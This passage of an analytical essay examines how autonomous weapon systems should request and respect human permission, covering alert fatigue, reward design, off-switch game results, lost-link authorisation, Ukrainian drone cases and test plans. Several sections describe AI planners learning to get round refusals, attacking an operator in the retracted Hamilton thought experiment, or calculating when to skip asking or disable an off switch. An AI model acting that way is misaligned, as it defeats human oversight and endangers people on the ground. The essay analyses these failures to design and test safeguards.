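A person's answers to repeated requests are not independent, because people remember what they said. The best evidence on repeats comes from medicine, where software interrupts clinicians with reminders and warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.27 million reminders between 2010 and mid-2013. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one for the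 same patient in the same year. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 10 per cent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, and by 30 per cent for each additional reminder per visit.

More repetition was therefore associated with fewer acceptances. This is evidence against the fear that a system will wear the operator down until they agree, but it suggests the opposite danger, that an operator who has dismissed the same request four times will also dismiss the fifth, which includes the launch rail. The evidence is indirect. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians and did not vary repetition experimentally, and dismissing a vaccine reminder is quick and rarely involves a superior waiting for the result. The effect was also less certain for drug warnings, which clinicians almost never accepted. Both dangers are reasons not to simply repeat a request, but permanently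 suppressing it avoids them only by discarding valid proposals.

Hospitals have tried other remedies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of such systems, lists requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding serious alerts and using software that learns which alerts a clinician tends to ignore. Both have proved feasible, but only in single-site studies, which are weak evidence for using them in a weapon system.

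Requiring a reason would make refusing slower than approving. It is better for the refusal to take effect at once and for the display to then offer three or four reasons that the operator can pick or ignore. Letting the software learn from past refusals when to stop asking is riskier. If an operator often objects to leaving the search, the software might stop consulting them and apply the timeout default, which could be to proceed despite their likely objection.

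A rule that lets the system repeat a refused request only when it has new evidence needs a threshold, because every new sensor frame is technically new evidence. Planners could require a change large enough to alter a reasonable person's answer, such as one that at least triples the odds or removes the stated reason for refusing. The threefold figure is a guess that needs testing with operators.

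### Software that scores only hits

How software behaves after a refusal also depends on how engineers scored it in training. Suppose they train a planner in a simulator and award 10 points for every target destroyed and nothing for anything else. If a person approves 60 per cent of the strikes, the planner averages 6 points per target when it asks and 10 when it strikes without asking. Each refusal means 10 fewer points, whatever the reason for it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, so if the simulator allows any way round the person, such as attacking from places where the link is poor, training will tend to find it.

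Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In PolitiFact's account, the drone's job was to destroy missile sites, and a human gave the final instruction. Training had favoured destroying the sites, so the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After more training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

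No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction of 2 June, which states that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton confirmed that the Air Force had never run the experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. Its reasoning is still sound, because penalising one way round a refusal leaves the others open.

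### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would do better by letting a person stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it would do and wait while the person either allows the act or switches the robot off. The robot's score is the value of the act to the person, which the robot is uncertain about.

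Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A reliable person knows which case it is and vetoes the act whenever it is harmful, and a vetoed act is worth 0.

Act without asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Ask a reliable person = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Switching off is worth 0, so asking is the best of the three options. The planner whose score counted only hits lost 10 points with each refusal, but here each refusal saves 20.

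Asking is better even when the act will probably turn out well. If the chance of +10 rises to 0.9, acting unasked is worth 7 and asking is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the act might turn out either way. The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. A robot that is certain the act is good expects no correct vetoes, and any mistaken veto leaves it worse off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

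The planner should therefore account for its uncertainty when choosing an action. If it converts 4 to 1 odds that an object is a launcher into the label "launcher" before choosing, its calculation will show no benefit from asking. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against overstating this uncertainty, because a robot that is uncertain about everything becomes useless.

### Where the assumptions fail

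Asking is worth less because operators make mistakes. At the original odds, asking the operator who approves 90 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones is worth 3.4 instead of 6, which is still better than doing nothing. Asking one who answers at random is worth −1.

Software that maximises expected value can bypass a cautious operator when an action looks good. If an action has a 0.9 chance of +10 and a 0.1 chance of −20, acting without asking is worth 7. Asking an operator who approves 70 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones is worth only 6.1, so the software would not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch. Software on an armed aircraft might similarly class a general as too unreliable to consult.

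Asking also takes time. If the launcher escapes in 30 per cent of cases while the general decides, asking is worth 6.3 at the higher odds even if the general is perfectly reliable, which again is less than 7.

A further assumption is that the person has all the information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that asking every time may then not be worthwhile, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, software has code to delete some files. Only the user can tell which of two operating system versions is running, and only the software has information about which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely.

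| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the software always asks but can't tell the user which code it has, a user with version 1.0 should refuse and a user with version 2.0 should approve, for an average result of +1. Under the best policy, which averages +1.75, the software runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code.

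If the request included the type of code, however, the user could approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of +2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to the person. This is a strong argument for QinetiQ's redesign, which supplies the missing evidence. But Garber and colleagues also find cases where adding a limited amount of communication makes the best policy defer less.

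*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which a person wrongly trusts a machine. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 per cent, so the grasp seems worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and the operator would allow it. The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket. But a request alone would not change the operator's mind and would reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

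Tong's remedy is for both sides to treat a request as a sign of danger. That can't work for weapon release, because when an aircraft must request permission for every strike, a request doesn't signal any particular danger. The request itself has to include any reasons for doubt. Tong also shows that the operator can learn from outcomes over repeated rounds, but with weapons, one of those outcomes may be a strike on the wrong truck.

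In the original game, which has only one round, the person is the robot's only source of information. An aircraft with four cameras on its team has other sources, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot in that position might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

For weapon release, the separate checker should require the person's approval even when the planner's calculations favour going ahead. Engineers can also change those calculations through training. They could give the planner full credit for proposing a strike on a real launcher, whether or not the person approves it, and deduct points for proposing one on a tanker. The planner's score would then be the same whether it accepted a refusal or got round it.

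## Preparing for lost links and short deadlines

A request is useless if nobody can receive it or if the answer would come too late. Someone then has to decide before the link breaks or the attack begins. Navies and air defence units have done this for decades, because a missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond.

### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, tracks them and fires without sending a request, though the crew can order it to hold fire. Aegis, which controls a ship's longer-range missiles, can also engage automatically when a target meets criteria the crew has set. Patriot, the system involved in the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, can do the same.

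A time budget shows why such modes exist. In an illustrative example, a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying just above the waves. The captain wants an interceptor to meet it at least 6 kilometres from the ship, to leave room for a second attempt. The interceptor averages 900 metres a second.

| | Missile at 300 metres a second | Missile at 900 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
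| Time until the missile is 6 km away | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Less the interceptor's flight to that point | 6.7 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Less launching the interceptor | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Less tracking and identifying the missile | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Left for a person to decide | 40 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Forty seconds is enough to answer a permission request, although four slow missiles arriving together would leave only ten seconds for each. Nobody has time to approve or veto a launch against the fast missile. A gun that opens fire at 2 kilometres leaves even less time, since the slow missile would hit the ship within seven seconds and the fast one in just over two.

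When there is too little time to ask permission for each shot, the only real human decision is to switch on the automatic mode. Orders should therefore specify who may switch it on, what warning justifies doing so, when to switch it off, and in which directions the weapon may not fire. In February 1991, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to decoy an Iraqi missile, and some of the rounds hit the battleship.

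*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to time-critical defence. That exemption is necessary because a fast missile doesn't leave five seconds to decide. For other strikes, five seconds is short, since a person can press a button in that time but can't study two pictures. A minimum also protects people only if the weapon holds fire when the time runs out without an answer.

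Many short deadlines still leave time to ask for permission. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to judge AI target recommendations. That is uncomfortably short for judging a strike, but it doesn't justify letting the weapon fire by itself.

### Setting limits before launch

Switching on an automatic mode is a form of advance authorisation, or permission given before the mission for a bounded class of later actions. Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 can also work this way. They circle over an area and attack once predefined conditions are met, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*.

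A commander who expects jamming in the launcher mission might sign the following order before take-off:

*Between 14:00 and 15:00, aircraft 3 may release one small bomb at a launcher of the named model inside the marked stretch of desert, if it has a clear view of the surroundings and detects no person or other vehicle within 200 metres.*

The limit on place prevents the most mistakes. Suppose the region has one truck that looks like a launcher for every two square kilometres, and the software mistakes 2 per cent of these trucks for launchers. A square 10 kilometres on a side contains 50 of them, so the chance that the software mistakes at least one for a launcher is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. A square 2 kilometres on a side contains two, and the chance falls to 4 per cent.

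A time limit helps for a similar reason. As the hours pass, more trucks drive into the area and the commander's information gets older. The limit on target type depends on how well the software recognises launchers. The limit on number caps the damage, but it doesn't make the first strike more likely to hit the right vehicle.

Number limits also fail easily when aircraft lose contact with one another. If the order allowed the team one release, each of the four aircraft might use it, unaware that another already had. Naming aircraft 3 in the order prevents this, but the team loses the option to release if that aircraft crashes.

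It is safer to authorise only a strike that the commander would accept with or without a link than to order the aircraft to "strike if the link fails". That order would let enemy jamming or a faulty radio give the aircraft more freedom than its commander allows when the link works. While the link lasts, the commander can use it to revoke the authorisation.

The order above names a model of launcher, so under Directive 3000.09 the aircraft would be acting as an autonomous weapon. If scouts have already found a launcher, the commander can authorise a strike on that one vehicle instead. This authorisation is much better because a person has chosen the actual target.

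Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) would base all control on decisions made in advance. It calls the requirement for human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine", and would shift responsibility to the choice of a program and the marking of an area on a map. Investigators could examine that decision afterwards. But a column of refugees may enter the area within hours of the marking, so the marking needs an expiry time. The claim about Ukraine is also overstated, since Ukraine's official rules still require a person at the final stage.

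### Advance control directives

A short list of limits records what a commander has allowed but doesn't show whether the commander understood the consequences. To address this problem, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" in a book chapter. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they could no longer decide.

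To prepare a control directive, a commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operations experts. The simulation slows down events that are too fast for people to follow, such as a response to a cyberattack, and speeds up slow ones, such as long undersea surveillance. The commander can then consider each decision at a human pace.

The finished directive describes the vehicle, the conditions it can work in and the missions the commander authorises. It records the commander's goals and accepted risks, and divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. It also has to cover failures to act. In one of Devitt's examples, an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat, and the commander should decide beforehand whether the vessel would reveal its position to help.

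Medical consent also suggests a test of whether the directive is valid. A patient given misleading information has not properly consented, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. By that standard, a general who signed thirty directives without reading them, or who never learned how often the software mistakes tankers for launchers, would not have made the decision the signature implies.

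The main objection is that people can't foresee the case they are consenting to. Devitt concedes much of this, citing extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held in advance are rarely detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine can't change its mind about the agreement.

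The second half of that reply is less reassuring than it sounds. A doctor reading an old directive can notice that it doesn't fit the patient's current situation, but an aircraft can detect a mismatch only if someone has programmed it to check for one. Patients also mainly accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of people on the ground who were never asked.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, raises a related legal objection. Once an enemy has jammed a drone, people can be liable only for what they did before launch. But nobody had seen the actual target at that stage, because the software is trained to recognise a category of target rather than a particular one. The commander may therefore escape blame for a strike that nobody foresaw.

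This is a strong objection to authorising strikes on a category of target in a place where civilians may be present. It is much weaker when a commander has identified one launcher in empty desert and the authorisation lasts ten minutes. Devitt's less controversial examples, which include sending robots to find trapped miners and using smart torpedoes to disable a ship, also involve fairly clear objectives.

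### What is known from Ukraine

Jamming has made these questions urgent in Ukraine. Both armies have made large-scale use of drones that can finish an attack without a link. The operator chooses the target while the link still works, and machine vision then locks the drone onto it for the last stage of the attack. Two cases appear to go further.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. In the interview, quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy described the drones' "Terminator Mode" and said "you cannot see the video, nothing".

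Only the fact that Kokhanovskyy made this claim is well established. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Ukrainian government has not officially confirmed the test and is unlikely to. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and that the company concluded its autonomous drones had killed them. That conclusion is plausible but unproven, because there is no video and many other weapons are in use along the front. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter because he is a manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

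If the account is accurate, the drones were authorised in advance to attack almost any type of target within a set area, and would have attacked a medic or a surrendering soldier as readily as anyone else. Small Wars Journal calls this a one-off test and reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, still requires a person at the last step.

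The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are much better documented. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. One drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel.

The evidence that this drone flew without an operator comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. They also recovered stored terrain images, as well as code that they said showed which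 targets the software could recognise. They believe that an operator chose a destination, such as a petrol station, and that the drone was meant to pick out a target there, such as propane tanks.

A drone with no antenna can't send a request for permission, so the physical evidence of autonomy is strong if the investigators, who belong to one side in the war, described it correctly. The New York Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

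Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the software may not have chosen the three victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering, so the deaths look like the result of a navigation failure during an attack that people had ordered. A permission request just before the final dive might have come too late to prevent the collision. But an operator with a working link could have seen people nearby and called off the attack earlier, if willing.

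Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

An advance authorisation depends on facts that can change after launch. The aircraft must still be able to tell where it is, what it is following and who is nearby. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that an aircraft should lose a permission immediately when the evidence behind it fails. The aircraft would regain the permission only after the evidence had stayed good for some time or a person had confirmed it.

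Oktenli is concerned that a simple program will restore full permission as soon as conditions seem to improve, such as when smoke clears for a few seconds or a position update arrives. If the evidence keeps crossing the threshold, the aircraft will repeatedly gain and lose permission to strike, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Engineers prevent a similar problem in thermostats by making the heating turn on at a lower temperature than it turns off.

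Suppose aircraft 3 has advance authorisation to strike the launcher, and an enemy interferes with its sensors in bursts, leaving 3 seconds of clean signal between them. One version of the software restores permission at once, and the other requires 10 unbroken seconds of good evidence.

| Time | Evidence | Software that recovers at once | Software that needs 10 good seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | Good | May strike | May strike |
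| 5–20 seconds | Bad | May not strike | May not strike |
| 20–23 seconds | Good | May strike | May not strike; the count reaches 3 |
| 23–30 seconds | Bad | May not strike | May not strike; the count returns to 0 |
| 30–33 seconds | Good | May strike | May not strike; the count reaches 3 again |
| 33–40 seconds | Bad | May not strike | May not strike; the count returns to 0 |
| 40–50 seconds | Good | May strike | May not strike; the count rises to 10 |
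| After 50 seconds | Good | May strike | May strike, if the authorisation still applies |

The software that recovers at once gets its permission back twice, once in each gap in the interference. If releasing a bomb takes two seconds, either gap is long enough. An enemy who controls the interference could open a gap just as the aircraft's camera passes over a decoy, and so help choose the target.

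The slower software never regains permission during a gap in the interference, but it also waits ten seconds after the interference ends before regaining it. A launcher driving at 10 metres a second covers 100 metres in that time, which rarely matters in open desert. A ship facing the fast missile couldn't wait that long. Oktenli accepts this and wants each kind of weapon to have its own recovery rule.

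Waiting also reduces the chance of being misled by a lucky run of clean samples. If random interference leaves each one-second sample looking clean half the time, three in a row will look clean one time in eight, but ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. But the rule shouldn't be too strict. A healthy camera that takes ten pictures a second and spoils 1 per cent of them will produce 100 good ones in a row only 37 per cent of the time. Planners could allow three bad pictures in a hundred without losing much protection.

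Oktenli also ties each permission to the evidence it was based on. Suppose the truck drives under a bridge and two similar trucks come out. Even if the camera then works perfectly for ten seconds, the old permission shouldn't pass to either truck, because the aircraft can't tell which one it was following. The old permission also shouldn't carry over if the position estimate jumps or someone updates the recognition software. Designers need to define which changes end a permission, since new pictures arrive many times a second and most change nothing important.

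A live approval that lapses while the aircraft waits for better evidence must stay lapsed. If the general approved a strike for 60 seconds and the evidence was bad for 90, the aircraft has to ask again, even if the pictures are now good. Improved evidence matters mainly for advance authorisations that are still within their limits.

Steady evidence can also be false. Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) warns that an enemy could distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings slowly over weeks while the swarm's records remain orderly. A false position signal that lasts a minute passes a ten-second test for steadiness. The aircraft therefore needs a second kind of evidence that the same attack is unlikely to affect, such as landmarks that its camera can compare with a stored map.

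So far, only simulations support the approach. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs in which a related design took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for software with a single threshold. The planned physical tests use a small rover and define an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit in force, which is very different from striking the wrong truck.

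Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) develops the recovery step further. The design combines five kinds of evidence, including operator confirmation and the time since the system lost its authority, and restores authority in four phases. According to the paper, nobody has proved that software can't bypass the check or tested the design with real hardware in the loop.

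### Whether jamming creates a safe zone

If bad evidence removes permission to strike, an enemy could jam continuously and move launchers safely. Oktenli replies that leaving the permission in place wouldn't defeat the jamming, and the weapon would fire with less idea of what it was hitting. The aircraft can still watch the launcher and guide other forces to it. Continuous jamming also helps those forces find the jammer, because it has to transmit.

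The reply is right about civilians on a road, but it leaves out a drawback of slow recovery. An enemy has to jam continuously to block permission if the software recovers at once, but needs only a one-second burst every ten seconds if the software requires ten good seconds first. The enemy gets the same safe zone with a tenth of the transmission, and Oktenli's own essay notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate.

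Designers can reduce this drawback by making each permission depend only on the evidence it needs. Radio jamming should not affect an advance authorisation that relies on the aircraft's cameras and internal navigation. Oktenli suggests that the aircraft could still be allowed to attack some classes of target when several independent onboard sensors agree, but would need fresh confirmation from outside for others. The enemy would then have to disrupt several kinds of sensor at once.

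The enemy will still have some protection, and for most targets a commander should accept that. For a launcher about to fire on a city, however, the commander may decide before take-off that four good seconds are enough. That decision accepts a higher risk of a mistaken strike, so it should be made by someone with the authority to approve the strike itself.

### What the aircraft may do in the meantime

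An aircraft that loses permission to strike still needs useful work. Oktenli calls for planners to design this reduced role before the mission, so that the aircraft loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed. For the launcher mission, the arrangement might look like this:

| What has failed | What the aircraft may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link to people | Take any step that needs a new yes | Search, follow the truck, store pictures, and use an advance authorisation that still applies |
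| Satellite navigation | Strike, or fly near the forbidden border, unless another method confirms its position | Follow the truck by camera and report its own position as uncertain |
| The view of the truck | Strike the truck | Move to a safe place with a better view and pass on the last known position |
| All three | Strike or close in | Fly to a planned holding area by its internal instruments, then return home |

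Phase changes are easier to prepare for than strikes because a mistake in one can usually be corrected. The timeout defaults already set for the launcher mission still work when the link is down: two aircraft may leave the search to follow a likely launcher, the move into attack position can wait with little harm, and an aircraft low on fuel turns for home.

"Proceed" is riskier during a long outage than after a single unanswered request. The aircraft might begin tracking, follow the truck out of the search area and take up a holding position, each time without an answer. Each step is reversible, but by taking all of them the aircraft could abandon the mission the commander ordered. Planners should therefore limit the whole sequence, for example by letting the aircraft follow one vehicle for at most 20 minutes before it resumes the search.

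Waiting also needs a limit. An uncrewed aircraft has no crew on board to get tired, but it uses fuel at the holding point and must keep enough to get home. The order should state how much fuel the aircraft must keep and which phase comes next when it reaches that level.

When the link returns, the aircraft should send a short account of what it did during the outage before it sends any new request. Otherwise the operator might receive a question about striking a truck without knowing that the aircraft had lost sight of it for four minutes.

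## Testing whether the arrangement works

Most published trials of aircraft that request permission were designed to show that one person can direct several at once. Someone judging a finished system also needs to know whether it could act without permission and whether the person's answers are any good, but the trials provide little evidence on either point.

### QinetiQ's Tornado flights

QinetiQ built up to its Tornado trial in stages. In October 2006, according to FlightGlobal's *Qinetiq will demonstrate MoD-funded programme in 2007*, an operator in the rear cabin directed the One-Eleven airliner through a mock attack on a moving ground target while the flight crew stayed in the cockpit. The company then tested the whole system in a simulator at Bedford, where the crews rehearsed the first sortie with the software and hardware they would later fly. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV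 autonomy* (2007) describes the flights, in which the Tornado's test pilot controlled the One-Eleven and three simulated aircraft only for the middle part of each sortie.

David Walker, the team's technical leader, told The Engineer (*Flight plan*) that the team mainly wanted to find out how directing the other aircraft affected the pilot's workload. The three simulated aircraft were boxes of hardware in the back of the One-Eleven. All four aircraft looked alike on the pilot's screens, and the pilot did not know which one was real. This was a good precaution, because a pilot who knew might have treated the real aircraft more carefully. Because the simulated aircraft were all aboard the One-Eleven, messages among the four presumably never had to travel by radio, as they would in a real team.

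The team kept the aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of one another because the data link might have failed at greater distances. That was sensible for a first trial, but it meant the team did not test the conditions in which a permission request is most likely to go unanswered.

The pilot coped well with the workload, and the Ministry of Defence planned to use the results to help choose its future mix of crewed and uncrewed strike aircraft. The accounts of the flights give no figures for how many requests the pilot answered, how long the answers took or whether any proposal was wrong. Tony Wall, who ran QinetiQ's air division, said much work remained before anyone could consider such a system for operations.

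### COMPACT and the NATO demonstrations

Military participants tried COMPACT, the British system of formal agreements, in 2017. In 2018 the defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, took it to Autonomous Warrior, an exercise in Australia. Dstl describes COMPACT as a tool for managing the policies that uncrewed systems must follow in complex and changing surroundings.

The exercise combined live vehicles with seven one-hour simulated trials. In the simulations, experts used AIM, a station for supervising many uncrewed vehicles, to work through 35 tasks and four types of event. Pongracic's *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* lists the measures, including response time, the accuracy of answers to a commander's queries, the accuracy of weapon engagements and the number of COMPACT violations. The experts also rated their workload, their trust in the system and its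 predictability.

Counting violations is a better test than asking a pilot how the flight went. Accuracy is less useful, because an aircraft can hit the right truck without anyone's permission. Seven trials are far too few to show that violations are rare.

NATO's HFM-170 report gathers member countries' demonstrations of one person supervising several uncrewed vehicles. In its opening chapter, *Introduction*, Draper and van Breda (2012) explain that several projects were making the vehicles more autonomous while little was known about how to combine that autonomy with human decisions. The demonstrations concentrate on interfaces and can help a designer choose a display, but showing that an operator can use a display doesn't show how many bad proposals the operator approves.

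More recent British trials have similar aims. In June 2025, one operator in a crewed command vehicle controlled three uncrewed air and land vehicles that detected and classified threats, according to the UK government. That September, BAE Systems and QinetiQ announced simulated trials of controlling drones from a Typhoon fighter, with real flights expected in 2026. BAE Systems, quoted by Janes, said the simulations were meant to validate connectivity, interoperability, the interface and "goal-based autonomy". A system could do well on all four and still accept an approval that arrives too late.

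None of these trials reported how many wrong strike proposals the operators caught, how often the system pursued a target after a refusal, or whether jamming could restore a permission too early. Laboratory studies of automation bias have counted wrong answers, but they used simplified tasks and displays rather than a finished weapon system.

### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

American testers have more demanding instructions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which takes place in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals specify what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it.

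Several of the manual's requirements apply to permission and consultation. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They must also find out whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers also measure how often the system performs unintended tasks, which would include an unauthorised weapon release.

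The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the person and the machine together. Testers must combine live equipment with simulation to explore failures safely, and attack the software with techniques such as evasion, which deceives it with misleading inputs. They also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Otherwise, a company could tune its software to the specific trucks in the test.

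Two Department of Defense guidebooks supplement the manual. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing "calibrated trust" (trust that matches the system's actual reliability) early enough to avoid costly redesign. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the difficulties of testing systems that greatly reduce or remove the operator's role.

The manual sets no number of trials and does not require a log of approvals. More seriously, its 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore does not cover planners rewarded only for hits, which may learn to get around a refusal of permission. Buyers should test such planners at least as thoroughly as the software the manual covers.

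### A test plan

The following plan begins with bench tests of the software, because they are cheap and a failure there makes the later tests pointless. Testers should set the pass marks before they see any results.

| Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a reserved act without a valid yes | Acts without a valid yes; valid approvals that the system blocks | Even one act without a valid yes |
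| Give operators wrong proposals | Share of wrong proposals refused and of right ones approved | Operators approve wrong proposals about as often as right ones |
| Refuse requests | What the system does next about the same target | It asks again without new evidence, or fails to ask when decisive evidence appears |
| Let requests expire | Actions taken on late answers | A late yes still works |
| Cut the link and restore it | Permission state, second by second | A permission outlasts its evidence or returns too early |
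| Reconstruct decisions from the log | Share of decisions that an outsider reconstructs correctly | The log can't show who approved an act, or on which evidence |

### Trying to act without a valid yes

For weapon release, engineers can replace the bomb rack with a recorder, so that the software runs as it would in flight and nothing falls. They then send it approvals that should not work. In the launcher mission, a valid yes might have to meet eight conditions:

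- It answers the current version of the request.
- It comes from someone entitled to approve this strike.
- Its digital signature is genuine.
- It names this target.
- It names this aircraft and weapon.
- It has not expired.
- Nobody has revoked it.
- The aircraft can meet every restriction attached to it.

Eight true-or-false conditions give 256 combinations (2⁸), and only one of them should open the rack. A test bench can run all 256 in minutes. Testing the valid combination matters too, because if a broken wire kept the rack from ever opening, the system would still pass the other 255 tests.

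If the rack opens 200 milliseconds after the checker accepts an approval, a revocation could arrive in between. Testers can send revocations at ten-millisecond intervals, starting before the check and ending after the release, to find the last moment at which a revocation still prevents the release. They should also send release commands from every other component connected to the rack, including the planner and the ground crew's maintenance equipment.

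The same bench can test the other reserved acts, such as crossing a forbidden border. It can also test consultation requests. The system passes if it follows the rules that planners chose for an objection and for silence.

### Counting the wrong proposals that people catch

The participants should be the people who will do the job, and their workload in the test should match the one they will have on the job. Testers rather than developers should write the wrong proposals, for the same reason that developers shouldn't see the test data.

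Suppose 12 officers each judge 40 strike proposals, 8 of them wrong. An officer who catches 6 of the 8 has a catch rate of 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 97 per cent, so the test gives almost no information about that officer. If the group catches 72 of 96, the interval narrows to roughly 65 to 83 per cent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers from the same officer tend to resemble each other.

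Testers have to score the right proposals as well, since a group could catch every error by refusing everything.

One wrong proposal in five is also far more than a good system would produce, and people look harder when they expect mistakes. A second session should therefore use a lower rate, such as one in fifty. Collecting 96 wrong proposals at that rate takes 4,800 requests, or 80 hours of operators' time at one minute per request. But if the catch rate falls from 75 per cent in the first session to 30 per cent in the second, a safety case should not use the higher figure.

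Some scenes should contain a danger that the software fails to report, such as a bus just outside the close-up picture. Testers can then see whether operators ever ask for the wider view.

### Refusing and then watching

A refusal test needs paired runs. In both, aircraft 3 requests permission to bomb a truck, and the commander refuses because the rear of the truck isn't visible. In the first run, nothing changes after the refusal, and the aircraft should not send another request. In the second, a launch rail comes into view a minute later, and the aircraft should then request permission again.

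QinetiQ's first design, which did not repeat a proposal after it was rejected, would have passed the unchanged run and failed the one with the rail. Software that repeats every request would do the opposite. A tester who did only one of these runs could therefore approve a bad design.

Testers should repeat the pair with a temporary refusal, with no reply, with a revocation, and with a deputy available to answer. They should check the aircraft's movements as well as their messages, because an aircraft that moves closer to the truck after a refusal makes the next refusal harder, even without sending another request.

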